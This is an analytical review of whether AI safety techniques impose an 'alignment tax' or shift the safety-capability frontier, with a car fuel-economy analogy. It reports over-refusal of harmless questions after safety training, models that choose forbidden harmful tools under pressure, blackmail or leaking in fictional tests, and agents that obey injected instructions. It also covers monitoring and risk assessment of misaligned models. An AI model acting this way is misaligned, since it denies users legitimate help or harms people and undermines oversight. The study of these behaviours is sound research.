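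Several of the paper's results suggest that the plain method was badly tuned. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as training used more of the original examples, in subsets that included 100, 300 and 600. Most of the safety gain therefore came before most of the loss in reasoning accuracy. The model also began to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. It had answered every such question in a test set before the safety training, but answered only half after 1,000 DirectRefusal examples.

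Another experiment froze the model and trained only a small add-on. With DGR's data, this gave a safety score of 98.7% and reasoning accuracy of 59.2%, slightly above the untrained model's, which would mean there was no tax. But the comparison run with the original data scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three refusal tests, which suggests that its training never took effect. Without a working comparison, it is unclear whether the rewriting or the add-on preserved reasoning accuracy.

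Even the size of the tax is uncertain. Huang and colleagues found that training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal lowered its MATH500 score by 43 points. Xie and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the first and lists the same training settings, found a drop of 18 points.

### Restricting the direction of each update

Training changes a model's parameters, and some directions of change damage general ability more than others. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 ordinary examples of mathematics, code and common sense through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They then restrict safety training to changes that barely affect the layers' outputs for those inputs.

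Suppose a tiny layer multiplies its two inputs by the weights (2, 3) and adds the results. Ordinary tasks always produce the inputs (1, 0), so the layer's output is 2. Changing the second weight from 3 to 5 doesn't affect that output, but it raises the output for a dangerous request with inputs (0, 1) from 3 to 5. If K holds the ordinary inputs and Δ is the change to the weights W, the method requires ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK. Real inputs use every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused. The threshold they choose determines how much ability the model keeps and how much safety it gains.

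In tests by Niu and colleagues, restricted safety training cut the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 13.8% to 0.5% on the HarmBench test, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 82%. Llama3-8B lost about three points on following instructions. Training with the same safety reward but without the restriction made the models safe but less able. A standard penalty on drift preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain. The researchers ran that penalty only at its default strength, so the comparison shows just one point on its trade-off curve between safety and ability.

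*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a related method, OGPSA. It computes which directions of change would most affect the model's performance on small sets of helpful and truthful answers, and removes the part of each safety update that lies along them. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the model's weights change by (0, 4). OGPSA recomputes the protected directions every few steps because they shift as the model changes.

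Plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B raised its score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5, and lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3. OGPSA scored 87.4 and 63.0. The mixture baseline, which sends requests at random to the original and fine-tuned models, would score 57.8 for following instructions if the proportions were set to match OGPSA's safety score. OGPSA is about five points above that. But GPM, an existing method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, scored 86.7 and 61.9, which is already about four points above a mixture with the same safety score as GPM.

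The paper's summary figure is less reliable. It averages percentage changes over ten benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, after two stages of safety training, the average gain is 42.7% with OGPSA and 34.0% with plain training. One of the ten benchmarks is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The original model answers only 3.33% of them correctly. Plain training lowers that to 0.53%, while OGPSA keeps it at 3.03%. Because the original score is so low, this 2.5-point difference enters the average as a difference of 75%. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA's lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.4. With a single stage of fine-tuning, plain training leads by 46.2% to 42.5%.

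### Training on fifty tokens

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) restrict which output probabilities training targets, instead of which parameters it changes. They first make a "teacher" by adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity so that it refuses every request, even harmless ones. They then find the 50 tokens whose probability the signal raises most consistently, such as those in "illegal" and "unethical". The original model answers 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities for only those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

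This worked well on two Qwen models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and general ability rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.2. On Llama-3-8B, the attack rate barely fell, from 3.75% to 3.54%. An older method, BFPO, reached 2.49% on that model with almost the same general ability. None of the five general tests specifically measures over-refusal, which is an obvious risk when the teacher refuses everything.

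The paper also contains a rare outside test of Niu and colleagues' method. The table gives each team's figures for the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training with the method.

| Model and test | Niu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 13.8 → 0.5 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SORRY-Bench | 41.9 → 19.5 | 19.3 → 19.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 7.5 → 0.2 | 2.5 → 2.5 |
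| Llama-3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 34.2 → 16.8 | 17.3 → 17.5 |

Li and colleagues found an improvement on only one of four models, Qwen3-4B. The method may be fragile, or their training run may have had little effect on the models, since general ability barely changed either. They are also a rival team, so they may have tuned the method poorly. The teams disagree even more about another baseline, W-DOOR. After training Llama-3-8B with it, Niu and colleagues measured 71.11% on school mathematics, while Li and colleagues measured 1.44%. A model that scores 1.44% has broken down, so outperforming it is very weak evidence that another method works well.

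### Text about AI in pretraining

The remedies above repair damage from late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier intervention. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

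The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. The team had written those documents around the same scenarios, so a second set of questions with no matching documents provides better evidence. On that set, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same further training and a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates on the first set were 34% and 9%.

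Adding the documents throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 0.49 to 0.45. Adding them only near the end, with at most a tenth as much synthetic text, lowered it only to 0.47. Without the special prompt, the misalignment rate after further training was 15.2% when the documents were added in the last 1% of training and 13.2% when they were added throughout. These two versions look like nearby points on the same trade-off curve between ability and safety. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips, so the team couldn't repeat runs to find out how much of a two-point difference is chance.

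The comparison also favours the new method because the later safety training dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, while the questions concerned deception and seeking power. A fair comparison would use later training aimed at the same risks. The measure is harder to interpret because a model that had read extra documents about *misbehaving* AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one after further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

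### Partial help instead of refusal

OpenAI's work on "safe completions" is more about over-refusal than reasoning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, which was trained to refuse or comply according to the user's apparent intent, gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when asked for the same information more bluntly.

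The new training scores the answer itself. One model rates its safety s from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness h, and the reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

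Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, data and amount of safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the versions' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new version's answers and 87% of the old version's as safe, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts about biological weapons, an automatic grader rated the two equally safe and the new version about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

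Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how helpfulness was scored. A bare refusal scores 1, and a refusal with safety advice scores 2 even though the user still doesn't get the requested help. The largest improvement, more than a full point, was on malicious prompts, while the gains were small on harmless and ambiguous prompts, where over-refusal matters most. The new version was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

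OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is the better test of the method. Researchers elsewhere have taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but makes its refusals more constructive.

### New knowledge or a repaired baseline

If a better-chosen update removes most of the loss, the earlier method was inside the frontier, and a careful developer might have done as well with existing tools. The table lists what each study did to rule out that possibility.

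| Remedy | Largest model | Did the team vary the rival methods' strength? | Data and computing power | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pretraining text | 175 billion parameters | Yes, on a small model | Training time doubled | Lin and colleagues found weight averaging better on two of three benchmarks |
| Rewritten data (Xie and colleagues) | 32 billion | Only the number of examples | Equal, apart from the rewriting | None known |
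| Restricted updates (Niu and colleagues) | 8 billion | No | 40% of the safety data the rivals used | Gain on one of four models |
| OGPSA | 8 billion | No | 61% more time than plain fine-tuning | None known |
| Fifty tokens (Li and colleagues) | 8 billion | No | 100 prompts; most rivals used a full dataset | None known |
| Text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | No | About 1% more text | None known |
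| Safe completions (Yuan and colleagues) | GPT-5 | No | Equal in the matched pair | None known |

The argument that remedies repair poor training rather than shift the frontier is strongest for the safety tax on reasoning models. Developers already knew they could limit the loss by training for less time, using fewer examples, training a small add-on or averaging the weights from before and after safety training. *Safety Tax* tried none of these. A remedy that recovers 30 of the 39 points its baseline lost may therefore have moved the frontier by much less than 30 points, or not at all.

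OGPSA is a mixed case. It describes its contribution as adapting the projection to safety training, not the projection itself, and GPM's result suggests that a developer familiar with research on forgetting could have had most of the benefit earlier. The remaining gain of about a point could be new. The comparison of Niu and colleagues' method with and without the restriction is evidence of a real discovery, because the reward was the same in both. However, the failed reproduction is a reason not to rely on the method yet.

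Of these methods, safe completions most plausibly shifted the frontier outward, because the matched models had equal amounts of safety training and human reviewers preferred the safe-completion model on both measures. But OpenAI compared only one setting of each method, so it didn't show how much of the gap a better-tuned refusal model could have closed. The paper is the only one of these since InstructGPT to test its method on a leading model of its time.

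*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. Newer papers aim to eliminate it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models with safety rewards that a program can check, counts no tax if the model reasons at least as well after safety training as before. That definition can hide a loss when the extra training also improves reasoning. Suppose a model scores 60 both before and after safety training, but would have scored 65 after the same amount of training without the safety part. The tax is zero by this definition, but a developer who chose the safety-trained version would give up five points.

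## Separating safety gains from general capability gains

The frontier has shifted outward when a developer builds a system that is both safer and more capable than known methods allowed at the same cost. Alignment research need not be the cause. For example, cleaner training data might help a model understand all kinds of requests, and its safety score would then rise because it makes fewer mistakes.

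*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. The paper also introduces a way to identify which safety tests make this easy.

### Computing a capability correlation

The method has four steps:

1. Test many models on a range of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
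2. Rescale the results so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. A model's value on it is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. This is the benchmark's capability correlation.

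Suppose there are five models and two capability tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 70 | −0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 0.0 | 40 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 2.0 | 70 | 60 |

When there are only two tests and their results tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2 (about 1.41). Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on both tests, so its score is −2.82/1.41, or −2.0.

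If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks, Σd² = 26 and ρ = −0.3. A developer could raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that would probably not help against jailbreaks.

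The table gives some of Ren and colleagues' results. Correlations are shown as percentages, and every test is scored so that higher means safer. The results cover models from 2024 and earlier, which current systems have long surpassed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
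| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks found in the wild | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A correlation of 82% is nearly as high as a typical capability benchmark's. The capability score is the first principal component of the chat models' capability results and captured 70.8% of their variation, so a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about √0.708, or 84%, with that score. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are nearly indistinguishable from capability tests, while Chatbot Arena also measures something else.

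The negative figures are a reason not to assume that more capable models are safer. Those models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

How a test is scored can matter more than its subject. Two common measures of calibration are the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, and the root-mean-square calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the calibration error only 20.1%. Suppose one model is right half the time and always states 50% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always states 85%. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by ten points, but the second has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0575 compared with 0.25, because the Brier score also rewards being right.

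A benchmark's high correlation with capability doesn't show whether a particular technique worked. If a new method added ten points of truthfulness to all five models in the example without changing their capability, their ranks would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.9. If the cost also stayed the same and no known method could have done as well, the new method would shift the frontier outward at every level of capability. The correlation is a reason to withhold credit from the method only if the models' capability has changed too.

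Applying each safety method to the same model helps separate safety gains from capability gains. Ren and colleagues think this norm is too weak, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers face strong pressure to raise their scores by any means, including using a bigger model. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as the calibration error does. This pressure is a good reason to use such benchmarks for public rankings, but judging a single technique still requires the same-model comparison, since even a well-designed benchmark can't show which of several changes to a model raised its score.

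Ren and colleagues go further and advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. This advice concerns where research is most needed, and it depends on larger models continuing to improve on these problems and on the benchmark capturing the problem. A model with more factual knowledge will do better on TruthfulQA, but it may still lie when it has an incentive to.

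### Four tests of agent safety

Many newer safety tests concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of these tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can judge if records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to conclude much.

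The other three tests ranked the same 18 models very differently. The table shows the leader on each test, along with Mistral-Large, which tied for last on AgentHarm. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge, harmless records recognised | InjecAgent, hidden instructions resisted | AgentHarm, harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
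| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and its lead on AgentHarm may partly reflect a lack of skill, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. InjecAgent has a similar problem, because Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable answer on only 116 of 300 items and its score of 0.32 excludes the rest. The score would be 0.74 if the unusable answers counted as safe and 0.12 if they counted as successful attacks. Improving such a model's general skill could therefore make it look safer or more dangerous without changing what it tries to do.

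Early in the project, Wang and colleagues thought they had found a trade-off. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02 and the apparent trade-off disappeared. Seven models were too few to give a reliable result, as a quarter of random draws of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the figure for 18 models is unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

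The measured correlation between capability and good behaviour also changed with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA, then put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding these acts was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Among 40 models, including newer ones, it was −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so it is unclear whether the relationship really weakened. The same knowledge score had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks.

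Models with similar capability could differ greatly in safety depending on who made them. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions without blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. After adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on this test and over half on a jailbreak test, though most developers contributed only a few models. Something other than general capability therefore separates these models, perhaps safety training or a skill that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

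R-Judge's headline metric has a simpler fault. The F1 score combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its score is

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Giving the same answer for every record scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini, which recognised 97% of the harmless records, scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the constant answer 0.5, the same as chance.

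Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the metric. R-Judge scores correlate with MMLU at +0.76 when measured by F1 and +0.71 by balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 by the share of harmless records recognised as harmless.

### Taking ability out of the test

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tried to measure what models are willing to do separately from what they are able to do. Each model received a task and two tools for it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, while up to 12 messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a larger financial loss. Using the harmful tool took no special skill, so a weak model could not pass by failing at the harmful act.

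On average, the 12 models chose the harmful tool 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate under pressure, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0%. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, while keeping its function and warnings the same, raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%.

The correlation with general capability was only about 0.10. Its direction is unclear because Sehwag and colleagues describe it in one place as a link between capability and safety, and in another as a link between capability and choosing the harmful tool. This ambiguity matters little, because with 12 models, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so there could be a substantial relationship in either direction. The result is therefore only weak evidence that capability and willingness are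 unrelated.

Studies also differ in what they count as capability. Sehwag and colleagues measured it with scores from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as an alignment benchmark. The scores come from people voting for the answers they prefer, and they may prefer an answer because it is cleverer or because it is more considerate.

### What a correlation shows about cause

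A strong correlation between capability and scores on a safety test has several possible explanations. The test may require knowledge or reasoning. Developers with enough money for large models may also pay for more safety training. Or the more capable models may be newer and have benefited from better methods for improving both capability and safety.

Suppose one developer has models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 42, 41 and 40. A second, which does much more safety training, has models with capabilities of 4, 5 and 6 and safety scores of 62, 61 and 60. Each developer's models get less safe as they get more capable, but the rank correlation between capability and safety across all six is +0.54. The second developer's safety training explains the whole difference, but an observer might conclude that capability brings safety. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the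 correlations within individual developers varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks.

A low correlation is just as ambiguous. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would measure nothing. A safety property could also have no overall correlation because capability helps with one part of it and hurts another. For example, better models might recognise more dangerous requests but do more damage when they comply. Evaluation awareness can make the correlation even harder to interpret if more capable models are better at detecting tests.

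An evaluator can use correlations to identify which safety scores to distrust when capability has also changed. To learn what caused the improvement, someone has to vary one cause and hold the others fixed.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers hope for a negative alignment tax, where the features that make a system aligned also make it more capable. Their reasoning is partly strategic. Companies have a strong financial incentive to build more powerful AI, so they will always be tempted to drop a safety technique that puts them at a disadvantage, but they would need no moral persuasion to adopt one that improves their products. In the best case, the technique would remove the danger and be so useful that no company could compete without it.

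The advocates argue that some techniques can move the whole frontier between capability and safety outward, though they don't claim that trade-offs would disappear. Their main example is training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 both more useful and less prone to harmful answers than the pretrained model underneath. Every leading company adopted it. They also cite rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, which they believe helped OpenAI's o1 solve hard problems and resist jailbreaks better. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had never confirmed training o1 this way. The advocates are most excited about a more speculative idea, systems that take other people's interests into account when they reason.

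Several critics objected to the baseline. Training on human feedback teaches a model to follow instructions, which may make it more useful, and to refuse dangerous ones, which may make it less useful. Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 on capability and 40 on safety. Training it only to be helpful raises the scores to 90 and 45, while training it to be both helpful and harmless raises them to 87 and 70.

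| Compared with | Change in capability | Change in safety | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | +27 | +30 | −27 |
| The model trained only to be helpful | −3 | +25 | +3 |

The bottom row is a fairer comparison than the top row, which advocates use. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system over an *otherwise equal* unaligned one, and a company that didn't care about safety would still train its model to be helpful. Measured this way, the tax is small but positive. One critic argued similarly that if a company could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere, the alignment work had a positive cost even if it improved the product.

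Another objection is that the gains are real but may not matter much. On this view, the risk of catastrophe depends on how much harder it is to build a safe and very powerful AI than a dangerous one. Alignment research could improve every product without narrowing that gap, and could even widen it. The advocates agreed that improving capability alone isn't enough. They want techniques that tie capability to safety, so that a company that leaves out the safety also loses the capability. Training on human feedback doesn't meet that standard, because a company can ask its raters to reward helpfulness alone.

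### The dispute over training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is also at the centre of an older argument about whether alignment research has advanced AI more than it has made it safe. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible alignment strategies involve people judging what a model does and training it accordingly, so researchers need to get the basic version working before they can study where it fails. He also wanted them to build small, controlled examples of the most dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well until it can seize control of its own reward.

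Christiano argued that training on human feedback made little difference to companies' profits at the time. He said that having a model imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would soon have developed training on human feedback. He expected safety researchers to contribute a small part of capability progress, because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. But he rejected the idea that all progress on the technique counts as progress on alignment.

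One of the critics who replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The critic also argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capability as roughly $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic had been warning for two years that the research was removing obstacles to selling AI.

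A defender replied that $10 billion was only 2–5% of the $200–500 billion that the critic thought the world was investing in AI that year. The defender estimated that this increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work) by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all might have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought these estimates were too low, guessing that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building it.

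Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without human feedback. Several commenters attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat window. Others proposed comparing two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which also underwent reinforcement learning from human feedback. People who had compared them reported real but modest differences. This comparison is the best evidence in the exchange, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods between the two models. The critic's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was reported, though only as a guess, to have been trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. It behaved so erratically that the critic thought it unfit to sell.

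The two sides also measured different things. Human feedback may well have shifted the frontier for each developer by making models more useful and less harmful at a given cost, but it could also have brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable. Even the small examples of dangerous failures that Christiano favours carry this risk, as one commenter objected, because a realistic example may need some of the abilities that would make a future system dangerous. Comparing two models can measure the shift in the frontier, but not how much sooner the next generation arrived.

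### Low risk from good alignment or from limited ability

The cause of a good safety record matters most when people use the record to predict how later systems will behave. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It based this judgement on several separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

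METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

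A simple formula shows why the reason matters. The risk can be treated as the chance that a model is severely misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, times the chance that safeguards then fail.

| Reason the risk is low | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk today | Risk if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough |
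|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alignment | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Limited capability | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.025% | 2.5% |

The two developers have the same risk today, so a record free of catastrophes wouldn't distinguish them. When the next model arrives, one developer's risk stays the same while the other's rises a hundredfold. If METR is right, Anthropic's low risk is closer to the bottom row, so it is poor evidence that alignment research has shifted the frontier.

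METR's judgement also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it required no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### A comparison that isolates the technique

To separate a safety technique's contribution from general progress, a developer can train four versions of a model with the same computing budget, one for each combination of old or new general training and old or new safety technique. The figures here are invented (capability, safety) scores.

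| | Old safety technique | New safety technique |
|---|---|---|
| Old general training | (80, 60) | (80, 66) |
| New general training | (88, 68) | (87, 75) |

Suppose a company's old product scores 60 on safety and its new one scores 75. Better general training accounts for eight of those 15 points, because the new model scores 68 with the old safety technique. The new technique adds the other seven and lowers the new model's capability by one point. On the old model, it adds six points of safety. A company that compares only the two products may credit the new technique with the whole gain.

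The shift may be even smaller than seven points. If the developer could have reached (87, 70) by making the old technique stricter on the new model, the frontier has moved five points at that level of capability. The developer should therefore run both techniques at several strengths. Training four versions of a leading model would be very expensive, so most developers would have to make these comparisons on smaller models and check the most important one at full size.

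The same approach could test METR's explanation. Anthropic could compare a model with a version that had the same general training but no alignment training, with monitors and filters switched off for both. The test would need to run in a sealed simulation and, as in the work of Sehwag and colleagues, offer harmful actions that require no special skill. If both versions chose those actions equally often, the alignment training would have done little to prevent them. If the aligned version chose them far less often, the difference would be due to the alignment training rather than limited capability. Switching the monitors and filters back on would then show how many of the remaining harmful actions they stop.

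## Measuring shifts across developers and over time

Training several versions of one model can show what a technique achieved inside one company, but not whether the best attainable safety has risen across the industry, because nobody can rebuild every company's models with the methods of three years ago. Economists face the same problem in most industries and have to work from the products that companies chose to sell. Cars are a close parallel because carmakers trade fuel economy against weight and power much as AI developers trade safety against capability.

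### Fuel economy and engine power in American cars

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, used about 27,000 records of cars and light trucks sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. His basic equation is

ln(mpg) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + other features + error,

where mpg is miles per gallon and torque is the engine's turning force. T takes a separate value for each year, starting from zero in 1980. The other features include the type of fuel and gearbox.

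The β coefficients measure the trade-off along the frontier, and the year terms, T, measure shifts in the frontier. If two cars from the same year are alike except that one is 10% lighter, they share the same T, so the difference in their fuel economy depends only on β₁. If a 1980 car and a 2006 car have the same weight, engine power and other features, every term except T cancels, and the difference in their fuel economy is what 26 years of engineering added.

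Knittel estimated that a 10% cut in a passenger car's weight is associated with about 4% more miles per gallon, and a 10% cut in horsepower is associated with about 2.6% more. The table applies his coefficients to the average car on offer in 1980 and in 2006.

| Change from 1980 to 2006 | Effect on ln(mpg) | Fuel economy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Outward shift (year term) | +0.511 | 1.67 |
| 14% more weight | −0.053 | 0.95 |
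| 123% more horsepower | −0.210 | 0.81 |
| 46% more torque | −0.017 | 0.98 |
| Fewer diesels, and slower progress with manual gearboxes | −0.050 | 0.95 |
| Predicted total | +0.18 | 1.20 |
| Actual change | +0.17 | 1.18 |

The frontier of car technology moved a long way, but carmakers used more than half of the gain for extra power and weight, so fuel economy improved by only 18%. Measuring fuel economy alone would have greatly understated the advance.

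For cars and light trucks together, Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose by about 15%. In a working paper of the same title, Knittel (2009) estimated the possible gain at nearly 50%. Most of the difference arises because the working paper reported changes in the logarithm as percentages. A change of 0.47 in the logarithm is an increase of 60%.

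The equation assumes that the frontier moved by the same percentage for small and large cars. Knittel relaxed this assumption in two ways. He estimated the trade-offs from the first three years alone and used them to predict the fuel economy of later cars, which gave a shift of 53% or 86%, depending on the form of the equation. He also compared each 2006 car with the four most similar cars from 1980, which gave 61%. The direction of the shift is clear, but its size is uncertain even with more than 14,000 records of passenger cars.

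The year terms also depend on which "other features" the equation includes. If it includes an indicator for turbochargers, the year terms exclude any gains from fitting more of them. Knittel left turbochargers out of his preferred version for this reason, though it made almost no difference. Similarly, an AI evaluator who adjusted for whether each system had a filter would exclude gains from adopting filters from the measured progress.

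### Spending that looks like progress

A carmaker can also raise fuel economy at a given weight and power by fitting more expensive parts. If the whole industry did so, the year terms would rise without anyone having discovered anything. Knittel had no data on manufacturing costs, so he tried three substitutes. Accounting for each car's price relative to others sold that year lowered the 2006 year term from 0.511 to 0.483, and accounting for its inflation-adjusted price lowered it to 0.500. Comparing luxury brands with ordinary ones from the same company, such as Lexus with Toyota, gave 0.460. On these figures, spending explains at most about a tenth of the apparent shift.

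Price is a poor measure of spending on engines, because it also covers leather seats and the manufacturer's profit. But the error could make the estimated shift either too large or too small. The working paper cites a finding that real car prices in Spain fell by 40% between 1981 and 2005. If American carmakers were likewise spending less on each car, the year terms understate the shift.

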